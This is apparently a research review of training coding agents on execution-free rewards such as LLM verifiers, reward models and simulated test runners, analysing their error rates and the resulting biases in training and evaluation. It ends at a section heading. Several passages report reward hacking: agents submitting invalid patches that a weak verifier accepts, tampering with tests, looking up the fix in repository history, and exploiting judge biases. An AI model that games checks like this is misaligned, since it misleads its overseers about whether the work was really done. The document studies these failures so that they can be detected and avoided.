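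El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models from labelled examples and used them to correct the advantages. This improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points on maths tasks but only 1.5 points on code. Cai and colleagues proposed a different correction that needs only the false rejection rate. Gupta and Joshi report that this correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when a checker rejected correct answers in certain formats, and by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers.

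Both methods assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether an answer is correct. Zhu and Kang found that Cai and colleagues' correction failed on their wrong reference answers, even when it used the true error rates. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either method on false acceptances that a model can exploit. An average error rate doesn't show which accepted patches contain the exploit.

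Egashira and colleagues used the correct checker for some of the training steps. Using it for one step in ten was enough to prevent most of the loss when accuracy would otherwise have levelled off. Preventing a collapse required using it for every second step, and the models usually still produced the rewarded phrase alongside correct answers.

### Is 93% accuracy enough?

In their abstract, Ugare and Chandra describe 93% as "approaching the reliability needed for execution-free RL reward signals" but do not specify what reliability is needed. The theory would require only an index above zero if the errors were random, and 0.86 is far above that, but even 99% might not be enough if an agent could exploit the errors.

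The closest result to a measured threshold comes from *VerifyBench*, a benchmark for judges that have a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report that training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The 93% figure would be just above the upper level. But these results are for particular judges and tasks, and they don't show what happens between 81% and 92%.

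*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast for judges that scored medical and scientific answers against checklists. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of two judges, agreed with a panel of stronger models 76–82% of the time. When it supplied the rewards, the scores it gave rose sharply during training, but the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. Among newly credited medical criteria, the share credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge. It showed no such trend with the stronger judge, which agreed with the panel 92% of the time.

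Accuracy does not reliably predict which verifier is better for training, though. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical, legal and financial tasks with up to 12 judges. They measured each judge's agreement with stronger models by F1, which combines precision with the share of met criteria that the judge recognises. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both scored about 0.76 on the hard medical tasks. Training Qwen3 8B with Gemma's verdicts produced one of the best results, while training it with its own verdicts made it worse than it was before training. The researchers say their results do not establish a universal threshold for verifier quality.

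None of these experiments trained an agent to fix issues in whole repositories. The 93% figure also comes from patches written by an agent that had not trained on the verifier's rewards, so the agent had no chance to learn the verifier's weaknesses.

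## What happened when agents were trained on execution-free rewards?

Reinforcement learning with execution-free rewards raised coding models' scores on SWE-bench Verified by about one to six percentage points in most runs with reported before-and-after scores. The model in the earliest run gained 29 points, but much of that came from learning to write its answers in the required format. With weaker verifiers, training collapsed or the agent learned to submit bad patches that the verifier accepted. Researchers have rarely trained the same agent once with tests and once with a verifier, so we can't easily tell how much better real tests would have done.

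### Rewarding similarity to the gold patch

SWE-RL, an early run by Wei and colleagues from February 2025, trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with text similarity to the gold patch, measured with `difflib`, as the reward. The model received the issue and the full text of several files, some of which needed no change, and wrote its edits in a single answer rather than working as an agent. Each of the 1,600 training steps used 16 answers to each of 32 issues, so `difflib` scored about 819,000 answers without running any of them.

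The researchers measured the effect by giving each model the files that needed editing, taking one answer per issue and running SWE-bench Verified's real tests on it.

| Model | Answers in the right format | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama fine-tuned on worked solutions | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Llama trained with SWE-RL | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the gain over the original Llama came from learning the format. The comparison with the fine-tuned model is more informative, because both trained models nearly always used the format correctly. The fine-tuned model was trained to imitate solutions that Llama generated from the same pull requests, along with other data. SWE-RL resolved 26 more of the 500 issues than the fine-tuned model did, a difference of 5.2 percentage points.

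SWE-RL's better-known result, 41.0%, depends on execution. The model wrote 500 patches for each issue, and the researchers ran tests, including some the model had written, to choose one.

A similarity reward penalises correct patches that look different from the maintainers' fix, which Wei and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. It also rewards broken patches that look like the fix, as in the Django example. Still, it correctly judged 73% of the patches that Ugare and Chandra tested (a Youden index of 0.46). It is also hard to exploit, which may be why such a crude reward works at all. The model never sees the maintainers' fix during training, so it can raise its reward only by guessing more of what they wrote.

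Training worked better with partial credit. Wei and colleagues trained another version that earned a reward only for reproducing the gold patch exactly, and it repaired fewer issues. Its average reward was still close to zero at the end of training because most bugs have many valid fixes.

For *Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA researchers instead had a language model, Kimi-Dev-72B, judge how similar the two patches were in meaning. A patch that changed nothing earned 0, and an unreadable one earned −1. They compared this reward with text similarity on an intermediate 14-billion-parameter model. The table gives the percentage of issues resolved, averaged over four attempts.

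| Reward | Given the right files | Given four retrieved files |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.7 | 38.8 |
| Text similarity | 42.6 | 41.2 |
| Text similarity, scores below 0.5 set to zero | 42.8 | 41.6 |
| Model's judgement | 43.0 | 42.3 |
| Model's judgement, scores below 0.5 set to zero | 42.9 | 42.1 |

The 72-billion-parameter judge beat text similarity by between 0.1 and 1.1 points. Because each reward was tested in only one training run, these differences are too small to show that the judge is worth its extra cost here. The researchers still used the judge for their final models. The 14B model rose from 39.6% to 43.1% in this stage of training, and two 8B models gained 5.2 and 5.6 points.

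*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a similar stage with a larger judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers used a judge because most of their tasks had no working environment. The model's score rose from 41.9% to 44.3% in a fixed pipeline like the one used for SWE-RL, and from 49.8% to 50.8% when it worked as an agent in OpenHands, an open-source agent program. The researchers ignored issues where no attempt scored above 0.5, because they found that these made training less stable and less effective. This fits the calculation in the previous section, where groups without a correct patch taught the agent only the verifier's mistakes. The researchers went back to running tests for the next stage, which trained the model as an agent.

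### A reward model that reads whole attempts

A reward based on similarity to the gold patch covers only the submitted patch, and it requires a known fix for every issue. Shum and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, built SWE-RM to score an agent's whole attempt without a gold patch or tests.

The researchers collected more than 400,000 attempts by three models at tasks from four public collections. They labeled the patches with fail-to-pass tests, so a patch that fixed the issue but broke something else could count as correct. Removing incomplete attempts, faulty tool calls and tasks that no attempt had solved left about 100,000 examples. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, to read the full record of an attempt and the final patch, then answer with a single token, yes or no. Training used ordinary next-token prediction on that token, and the relative probability of the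 two answers gives the score.

The reward model's context window matters because attempts are long. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, only 12.5% of attempts fit, and picking the highest-scored of 32 attempts resolved 67.4% of issues. With 256,000 tokens, every attempt fit, and the share of issues resolved rose to 74.4%.

Reward models trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes made worse choices as the number of candidates grew, because a larger pool is more likely to include a bad attempt that is scored too highly. More training data improved selection up to about 25,000 examples and very little after that, although calibration kept improving.

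Using the final reward model to pick the best of 32 attempts raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% and the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. The reward model was only moderately good at separating correct from incorrect attempts, with an AUC of 0.783 for Flash, 0.768 for Max and 0.748 for OpenHands-LM-32B, another open model. Under the statistical model used earlier for the checklist method, these values imply a Youden index of about 0.36 to 0.42. Ugare and Chandra's verifier reached 0.86 on a different set of patches, but it could read the gold patch and the tests.

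### Two verifiers that selected equally well

Before building the final model, Shum and colleagues compared two smaller-scale reward models, which they call A and B. The two were about equally good at best-of-k selection, but only A worked as a training reward.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Correct to incorrect examples | 2:1 | 1:4 |
| Who made the attempts | Several models | Claude Sonnet 4 |
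| Source of tasks | Several collections | SWE-rebench only |
| Gain from best-of-k selection | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.095 higher than B | 0.095 lower than A |
| Calibration error | A third of B's | Three times A's |
| Agent trained on its scores | Improved steadily | Became unstable, then collapsed |

Verifier B often gave low scores to correct attempts and high scores to incorrect ones. Best-of-k selection can hide such errors because it depends only on which attempt scores highest, but in reinforcement learning every attempt's score affects the update.

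Shum and colleagues explain the difference with the simplest form of policy gradient, the family of methods that GRPO belongs to. The update is an average over attempts:

update = average of (score × direction that makes the attempt more likely).

The ideal update would replace the score with 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for an incorrect one. They connect each metric to a way in which the real update can differ from the ideal one:

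- Best-of-k selection fails when an incorrect attempt has the highest score, and that attempt then receives the largest weight in the update.
- A low AUC means that many incorrect attempts outscore correct ones, so the update favours the wrong attempt in many pairs.
- Poor calibration distorts the size of the reward. If attempts that score 0.9 are correct only 60% of the time, the update favours them too strongly.

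A perfectly calibrated verifier doesn't necessarily give the ideal update on average, although the paper concludes that it does. Suppose an agent solves half of its issues in 90% of attempts and the other half in 10%. A verifier that gave every attempt at an easy issue 0.9 and every attempt at a hard one 0.1 would be perfectly calibrated and have an AUC of 0.90. But GRPO compares attempts only within an issue, and those would all have the same score, so the agent would learn nothing.

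This also affects the paper's AUC figures, because Shum and colleagues calculated them over all 16,000 attempts at 500 issues together. Part of a high AUC may come from recognising easy issues. For example, an older reward model from the SWE-Gym project had an AUC of 0.776 on Flash's attempts, almost the same as SWE-RM's 0.783, but its best-of-32 selection resolved only 51.2% of issues, slightly fewer than a random choice. This may be partly because it could read only 32,000 tokens. An AUC calculated separately for each issue and then averaged would be a better guide to a verifier's value in training.

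Poor calibration can also be harmless. If a verifier added 0.2 to every score, GRPO would remove the 0.2 when it subtracted the group mean. Halving every score of a well-calibrated verifier would ruin its calibration but cut the variance of the simple update to a quarter, which contradicts the paper's argument that poor calibration always makes updates noisier.

Another experiment by Shum and colleagues suggests that much of their models' calibration error is of this less harmful kind. They varied the share of correct examples in a fixed amount of training data, then scored attempts made by Max, which resolves 67% of issues.

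| Correct to incorrect examples | Share correct | Calibration error | AUC | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 67% | 0.121 | 0.755 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 50% | 0.157 | 0.734 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 33% | 0.371 | 0.736 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 20% | 0.299 | 0.742 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 11% | 0.541 | 0.738 | 70.6% |

The calibration error grew more than fourfold, while AUC and selection hardly changed. A model trained mostly on incorrect examples learns to give scores that are too low for an agent that usually succeeds. Verifier B was trained on a 1:4 ratio of correct to incorrect examples, so its poor calibration may partly reflect a general tendency to score too low, which group normalisation would largely remove.

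That leaves several possible causes for the collapse. B ranked attempts less well than A overall, and it had learned only from Claude's attempts, while the agent being trained was a Qwen model. A and B differed in three training choices at once, so the comparison cannot separate these causes. It does show that a good best-of-k result doesn't guarantee that a verifier will work as a training reward.

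### Tests, scores and both together

Shum and colleagues then trained the same starting model on four different rewards. The model was a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that already had some practice as an agent. The agents worked in real containers throughout. Shum and colleagues used GSPO, a training algorithm similar to GRPO that also standardises rewards within each group.

The hybrid reward adds the reward model's score to the test result:

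- 1 + score if the tests pass
- score if the tests fail
- −0.5 + score if the agent does not finish.

Since the score lies between 0 and 1, an attempt that passes the tests always earns at least as much as one that fails them. The score ranks attempts that have the same test result.

On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained on the hybrid reward resolved 54.8% of issues, compared with 51.8% for the agent trained on tests alone. Training on the reward model's score alone brought faster progress at first but weaker progress later, which the researchers attribute to errors in the score. They also tested the agents on four other benchmarks.

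| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Reward model only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

On these benchmarks, training with the reward model alone worked about as well as training with tests. This is the best evidence so far that an execution-free reward can match tests for an agent in real repositories. The result is surprising because the reward model's AUC is modest. One possible reason is that the test reward was flawed. It used only fail-to-pass tests, and Shum and colleagues point out that many tests in the automatically built training tasks are unreliable. A stricter test suite might have beaten the reward model.

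The hybrid reward's three-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is a difference of 15 issues, with each issue attempted once. If the two agents had different results on a fifth of the issues, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. The hybrid agent also led on all four other benchmarks, so its lead is less likely to be due to a lucky set of issues. But all five results come from one trained model per reward, and another training run could turn out differently.

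The poorly calibrated reward model in the last row is separate from A and B. Shum and colleagues trained it on only 5,000 examples, all of them attempts by Claude at tasks from a single collection. They describe its selection performance as comparable, but its AUC was lower and its calibration was worse. The large losses in the table therefore show how much a weak reward model can harm an agent, but they don't isolate the effect of calibration.

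With the hybrid reward, the verifier's scores alone also determine the advantages in some groups. If all eight attempts fail the tests, only the scores differ, and standardising magnifies even tiny differences. If seven failing attempts score 0.10 and the eighth scores 0.14, the eighth has an advantage of +2.65, just as if it alone had passed. This gives the agent useful feedback on hard issues, where tests would give none, as long as the scores reflect partial progress. Otherwise, the agent learns from noise. The average results suggest that SWE-RM's scores helped more than they hurt in such groups, though the paper doesn't separate these groups from the rest.

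Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, obtained a similar ranking without a separate reward model. The agent being trained compared pairs of its own attempts that addressed the same issue and had the same test result, and judged which showed better debugging. The wins and losses became a small extra reward, limited so that a failing attempt could not score higher than a passing one. This improved Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark of more recent issues. Like the hybrid reward, the method still needs a test run for every attempt, so it improves the training signal but does not reduce the number of test environments needed.

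Execution-free feedback can work better than tests as a training reward when a model rarely passes the tests. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compared rewards for DiffuCoder, a model that refines a whole program over several passes instead of writing it from start to finish. One reward came from static checking, in which software looks for defects in code without running it.

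| Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | Time per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9% | 60.8% | 14.9% | 29.3 s |
| Static checking | 67.1% | 61.7% | 15.5% | 26.5 s |

The gain is large on only one of the three benchmarks, all of which contain short, self-contained programs. A static checker can find an undefined variable, but it usually cannot determine whether a program does what the task requires. So it is more likely to help a model that still makes basic mistakes than an agent that already writes working code.

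### Replacing the containers as well

In SWE-World, Sun and colleagues trained agents without containers. Besides the command simulator described earlier, they trained a language model to simulate the final tests.

The simulated test runner reads the issue, the gold patch, the agent's patch, the relevant code and the tests. It also receives a short analysis of the bug that another model prepared from the gold patch and tests. It reasons about what each test would do, writes a test report and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Sun and colleagues trained it on 21,000 real test runs, half of them successful. A larger model wrote the reasoning for each example. It was shown the true result but told to write as if it did not know it. A language-model judge then removed explanations that gave the result away.

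The table compares the trained test runners with two general models that Sun and colleagues only prompted to do the same task. The false acceptance rates and Youden indices are calculated from the paper's accuracy, precision and recall, which imply that about 55% of the attempts were correct.

| Simulated test runner | Accuracy | Precision | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate (derived) | Youden index (derived) |
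|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1, prompted | 74.0% | 70.9% | 11% | 44% | 0.45 |
| GLM-4.7, prompted | 76.8% | 76.3% | 16% | 31% | 0.52 |
| Trained 32B model | 75.4% | 77.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.50 |
| Trained 72B model | 77.0% | 78.0% | 19% | 27% | 0.53 |

Training made the models stricter but hardly better overall than GLM-4.7 with a prompt. All four scored well below the 93% of Ugare and Chandra's verifier. That verifier also had the gold patch and tests, but it could search the repository, used a stronger model and judged different patches. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

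Sun and colleagues used the trained 32B model in all the experiments described below. If its errors were random and half of the attempts were correct, training would need about four times as many rollouts as with perfect rewards, according to the formula in the previous section.

The researchers first had two strong agents attempt tasks in the simulated environment, and used the test runner as a filter, keeping about 5,700 attempts that it accepted. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on these raised its score from 6.2% to 52.0%. In a comparison using equal numbers of attempts, the same model scored 52.2% when fine-tuned on simulated attempts and 51.4% when fine-tuned on attempts from real containers. The difference is only four issues, which suggests that simulation did little harm at this stage. Combining the simulated attempts with 3,600 others from real containers gave 53.8%.

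If the test runner was as precise on these attempts as on the benchmark, more than a thousand of the 5,700 were wrong. Fine-tuning may still work despite these errors because a failed attempt by a strong agent still shows how to search a repository, reproduce a bug and use the tools. How an attempt proceeds seems to matter as well as its result. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model assess attempts against written criteria for good and bad behaviour. Fine-tuning on attempts selected this way gave better final test results than fine-tuning on attempts selected by test results alone.

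Sun and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, with the simulated test results as the only measure of success. The 32B agent improved from 52.0% to 55.0% (15 more issues), and a 4B agent from 25.6% to 30.0% (22 more). They did not repeat this stage with real tests, so the experiment shows that the simulated rewards were useful, but not how much accuracy was lost by using them instead of real ones. They say that their agents significantly outperform ones trained with real execution, but the closest of these, FrogBoss-32B, solved only two fewer issues than their 32B agent (54.6%) and was trained on different data.

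Finally, the test runner chose among eight attempts per issue, which raised the result from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two earlier verifiers reached 59.4% and 59.6% on the same attempts. The comparison heavily favours SWE-World, because its test runner reads the gold patch and the tests, while the other two judge each attempt from its record. A developer with an unsolved bug has no gold patch, so the 68.2% is weak evidence of how well the method would choose patches in practice.

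Even the 55.0% may be slightly too high. It matches the single-attempt score in the selection experiment, where the attempts came from the simulated environment. The model that simulates command output receives the gold patch and instructions to compare the agent's changes with it, so its output could give the agent hints that a real program would not.

### Agents that exploited the verifier

SWE-World also reports an agent exploiting an execution-free reward in real repositories. Sun and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with a test runner that did not reason before giving its report and reward. After about 20 steps, the agent's attempts suddenly became much shorter. According to the researchers, it had learned to submit quick, invalid solutions that the test runner wrongly marked as correct. In the main run, attempts became only slightly shorter while the reward rose steadily.

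When trained on 4,000 examples, the test runner was 57.8% accurate without reasoning and 71.2% accurate with it. If half of the attempts were correct, 57.8% accuracy would correspond to a Youden index of about 0.16. Random errors at that level should slow learning, but they should not reward ever shorter attempts. The collapse therefore suggests systematic errors that the agent could trigger by changing its behaviour, as in the arithmetic experiments with faulty checkers.

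The main run used a test runner with an index of about 0.50 and showed no such collapse. This does not establish that 0.50 is safe, because longer training would have given the agent more time to find weaknesses. The reward rose during training, but it would also have risen if the agent had been exploiting the verifier. The improvement in real test results at the end is better evidence that the agent learned to write working patches.

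Agents can also exploit real tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes coding agents that looked for the fix in the repository's history, altered tests or wrote patches that fitted only the visible tests. After the researchers closed the obvious loopholes in the environment, these shortcuts no longer helped on average. Attempts that tampered with tests passed 47.3% of the time, 12.7 points less than attempts overall. The researchers still expect stronger agents to find new shortcuts. Developers can block access to a repository's history or restore altered test files before grading, but the weaknesses of a language-model verifier are harder to remove because they lie in its judgement of code. Developers may discover them only when an agent starts to exploit them.

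## Do a verifier's error rates hold when the agent it judges changes?

A verifier's error rates probably change with the agent it judges, at least when the verifier sees only the issue and the patch. In a comparison of 35 coding agents, language-model judges accepted broken patches more often when a stronger agent had written them. Training is meant to strengthen an agent, so an error rate measured before training may understate the rate afterward. Giving the verifier a gold patch and tests should make its error rates more stable, but no published study appears to compare such a verifier's error rates across agents.

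### Three judges and 35 agents

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li kept the judges fixed and varied the agents. The 35 agents were public entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. All used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program that lets a language model work through a command line, and they differed mainly in the model and its settings. They resolved between 20.0% and 77.6% of a sample of 250 issues. Each judge read the repository's name, the issue and one patch, then decided whether the patch resolved the issue. Li compared these verdicts with the recorded test results for 8,743 patches.

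| Judge | Median false acceptance rate | Range across agents | Median false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% |

The judges accepted most correct patches, but two of them also accepted about two-thirds of a typical agent's broken ones. Part of the variation in this second rate between agents is noise, because the strongest agents had fewer than 60 broken patches each.

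### Comparing failures on the same issue

The ranges alone don't show that the agent causes the difference, because strong agents fail mainly on hard issues, where judges also accept more broken patches. The three judges accepted broken patches 38 to 48 percentage points more often for issues that no other agent had solved than for issues that every other agent had solved.

Li therefore compared agents on the same issue. Suppose eleven agents' patches for an issue all fail the tests. If the judge accepts one agent's patch and four of the other ten, that agent scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for the issue. Averaging these scores over issues shows whether a judge is unusually lenient toward one agent's failures, regardless of which issues that agent fails. Li made the same comparison for correct patches, then subtracted one average from the other to see how well the judge separates an agent's good patches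 from its bad ones.

The table shows the rank correlation of each average with the share of issues the agent resolved. A value of +1 would mean that the agents ranked in the same order on both measures.

| Judge | Leniency toward failures, 35 agents | Separation of good and bad, 35 agents | Leniency toward failures, 8 OpenHands agents | Separation of good and bad, 8 OpenHands agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
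| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.83 | −0.78 | +0.91 | −0.98 |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.76 | −0.72 | +0.98 | −0.95 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.87 | −0.74 | +0.95 | −0.88 |

Among the 35 agents, the mean correlation for failures was 0.82. The judges' acceptance rate for incorrect patches was 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. They also accepted more of the stronger agents' correct patches, but this increase was smaller, so they were worse at telling those agents' good patches from bad ones.

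Li checked whether the pattern could come from which issues each agent solves. Shuffling the verdicts among patches for the same issue with the same test result reduced the average correlation to almost exactly zero. Empty patches, which every judge rejected, explain only a little of the effect, since the correlation was still 0.78 without them.

The eight OpenHands configurations come from a follow-up that Li planned after seeing the original results. The follow-up used the same judges and prompt with a different agent program, and the pattern was at least as strong. But it used the same 250 issues, so it doesn't show that the result holds for other repositories.

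Li found a similar tendency outside coding, in a benchmark where experts had labelled the work of four web-browsing agents. All 15 automatic evaluators were more lenient toward the strongest agent's failures than toward other agents' failures on the same tasks, by an average of five points.

### Possible reasons

Stronger models may make mistakes that are harder to detect. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's answers to maths, knowledge and logic questions without a reference answer. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The researchers used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so the difference does not come from strong models failing on harder problems.

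Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other visible errors, while strong models tended to miss a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake. A coding equivalent might be a patch that handles the reported input and fits the surrounding code but misses a second place where the same bug occurs.

Alternatively, the tests may be wrong more often about strong agents' patches. Li had GPT-5.5 review 489 patches. It could see the issue, the maintainers' fix and the tests, but not the test results or the judges' verdicts.

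| Test result and judges' verdict | Patches reviewed | GPT-5.5 disagreed with the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Failed, but most judges accepted | 175 | 41 (23%) |
| Passed, but most judges rejected | 175 | 86 (49%) |
| Failed, and all judges rejected | 69 | 2 (3%) |
| Passed, and all judges accepted | 70 | 2 (3%) |

If GPT-5.5 was right, some of the judges' apparent errors were errors in the tests. But among failing patches that the judges accepted, the share whose test results GPT-5.5 disputed was unrelated to the agent's strength (correlation −0.003). Adjusting for the disputed results lowered average false acceptance rates by only two to four points. GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, and human reviewers had not yet labelled any of the patches that Li prepared for them.

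Error rates can also change because agents have different habits, and the change may lead a verifier to rank the better agent lower. In one set of simulated retail customer-service conversations, GPT-4o's success rate was 9 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but 17.8 points higher according to the verdicts of GPT-6 Sol, the verifier. Claude often wrote to the customer and used a tool in the same turn, which the written policy forbade but the official score ignored. GPT-6 Sol cited this rule in about a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations. A code verifier could make a similar mistake if it penalized a harmless coding habit that training made more common.

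Li's study is observational. The agents differ in their models, release dates and reasoning budgets, so the correlation does not prove that training one agent would raise its false acceptance rate. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding after 87% of the patches, and Li reports its results separately. The study has a single author, who used GPT-6 Sol, one of the judges, for much of the analysis and writing. The code and individual verdicts are not public, so other researchers would have to repeat the work to check it.

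### Correcting with an older agent's error rates

A developer who knows a judge's error rates can rearrange the earlier formula for the share of accepted patches to estimate an agent's true success rate:

estimated success rate = (share accepted − false acceptance rate) / Youden index.

The formula works if the verifier's error rates are right for the agent it judges. Measuring those rates requires test results, so an evaluator may want to measure them once on an old version of the agent and reuse them for the new one.

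Suppose the old and new versions both resolve 60% of issues. The judge accepts 80% of correct patches from either version, but 40% of the old version's broken patches and 50% of the new version's. Its Youden index for the old version is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40.

| | Old version | New version | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Share accepted | 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64% | 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68% | 4 points |
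| Corrected with the old error rates | (0.64 − 0.40) / 0.40 = 60% | (0.68 − 0.40) / 0.40 = 70% | 10 points |

Without the correction, the judge reports a false improvement of 4 points. The correction treats the extra acceptances as evidence of correct patches and divides them by 0.40, which turns 4 points into 10. More generally, the error after correction is

(change in acceptance of correct patches × *p* + change in false acceptance rate × (1 − *p*)) / old Youden index,

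where *p* is the new version's true success rate. Statisticians call the part in brackets differential error, because it comes from a difference in error rates between the two versions.

Li compared 20 pairs of older and newer configurations, such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, using three judges, for a total of 60 comparisons. The uncorrected verdicts misstated the difference between the two versions by an average of 3.8 points. Correcting them with the older version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons less accurate. The judges' median Youden indices were 0.19 to 0.38, so the correction multiplied differential error by roughly three to five.

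The uncorrected comparisons did better partly because two errors offset each other. A judge that is poor at telling good patches from bad ones understates a real improvement, while greater leniency toward the new version's failures overstates it. The correction removes the understatement but magnifies the overstatement.

Small samples also contribute, since the correction divides random error by the Youden index too. But when Li simulated judges whose errors depended only on the issue and the test result, the correction multiplied the average error by only 1.7, compared with 5.2 for the real judges. With Claude Opus 5.5, on the patches it did judge, the error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points. Under the formula, a higher Youden index or steadier error rates would produce such a small increase.

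*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) derives the same kind of bias for agents in general. It also shows that taking a majority vote over repeated answers can increase a judge's errors. If a judge is right about a certain patch 40% of the time, a majority of nine independent answers would be right only 27% of the time.

The uncorrected judges were still useful for broad comparisons, as their rankings of the 35 agents agreed fairly well with the test-based ranking (correlations of 0.71 to 0.79). They were less reliable for small differences. In one update of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the test-based score fell by 0.4 points, while the scores from GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol rose by 8.0 and 9.6. Two checkpoints from the same training run may differ by only a few points, so errors of this size could show an improvement where there was none.

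### Would a gold patch and tests keep the error rates stable?

Ugare and Chandra report 93% accuracy for a verifier that reads the gold patch and tests, but all 200 patches came from one agent. Gupta and Joshi hypothesize that reference-based checkers become less accurate as the agent improves. Their main evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, whose verifiers had no reference.

A gold patch would probably help. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers without a reference often solve the problem themselves and compare the answers. On the hardest problems, 39% of false rejections contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution. A gold patch would give the verifier a reliable solution to compare with, and the tests would show which behaviour matters, however convincing the agent's patch looks.

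Judges seem to rely on a reference when they have one. In *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026), four judges assessed the values that agents passed to software tools. Replacing the correct reference value with a wrong one on two of the benchmarks lowered the judges' acceptance rate for correct values by 15 to 57 percentage points. This suggests that a good reference limits the influence of the agent's style, but also that a flawed gold patch could mislead the verifier about every agent.

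Results from coding are consistent with this, although they come from different judges. Ugare and Chandra used patches from an agent that resolves about 77% of issues, making it about as strong as the best of Li's 35. Opus 4.5 judged these patches with 86% accuracy in a single call that included the issue and the gold patch but no tests. Because half of the patches were correct, this corresponds to a Youden index of 0.72, far above the 0.19 to 0.38 in Li's study. A gold patch therefore seems to remove much of the difficulty of judging a strong agent.

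This also means the 93% figure does not come from a weak agent whose patches are easy to judge. If Li's pattern applied to this verifier, it would do at least as well on weaker agents and worse on stronger ones. The verifier accepted 17% of the broken patches in the hard pairs, compared with at most 14% of ordinary broken patches, which gives a rough idea of how much worse. If an agent's remaining failures all looked nearly right, the false acceptance rate might rise toward 17%.

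An agent can learn to exploit a verifier even when the verifier has the gold patch. The simulated test runner that led to the collapse in SWE-World had both the gold patch and the tests.

Zeng and colleagues report a more encouraging result with their verifier, which reads the gold patch and explores the repository. They used it to select attempts for fine-tuning and then to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. The resulting agent performed as well as one trained with real environments. The verifier's error rates may still have risen as the agent changed, but not enough to cause a visible loss in that run.

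### Training against a fixed verifier

Li's agents presumably never trained on the judges' verdicts, so the study measures only how errors change as agents get stronger. Reinforcement learning on a verifier's verdicts can favour the kinds of broken patch that the verifier accepts, as in the earlier examples, so the false acceptance rate can rise even though the verifier has not changed. Researchers call this over-optimisation when the verifier's scores keep improving after the patches' true quality has stopped improving or begun to fall.

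*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows this happening in medical question answering. With the weaker of two verifiers, the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked after 200 training steps. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain, though the scores the verifier gave were still rising. With the stronger verifier, the benchmark score kept improving until training ended. Larger models had the same problem. The share of new credit that was undeserved rose by about 25 points for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

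The verifier made much the same kinds of mistake throughout training. For instance, it often gave credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. The model only had to produce more answers that triggered these existing mistakes, not find new weaknesses. Examining a verifier's errors before training can therefore show which kinds are likely to become more common, though not by how much.

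Gupta and Joshi describe several other cases in which a score and true quality separated:

- A small model trained on the scores of a model that grades individual reasoning steps fell from 71% to 31% on school maths problems.
- In a run where the majority answer in each group served as the reference, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.
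- Researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases. Models learned to exploit six of them after between 68 and 478 steps, but never exploited the other two.

Errors do not always grow. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, incomplete tests wrongly accepted some short Python programs, but the amount of undeserved reward did not increase over 800 steps.

### Measuring the errors again during training

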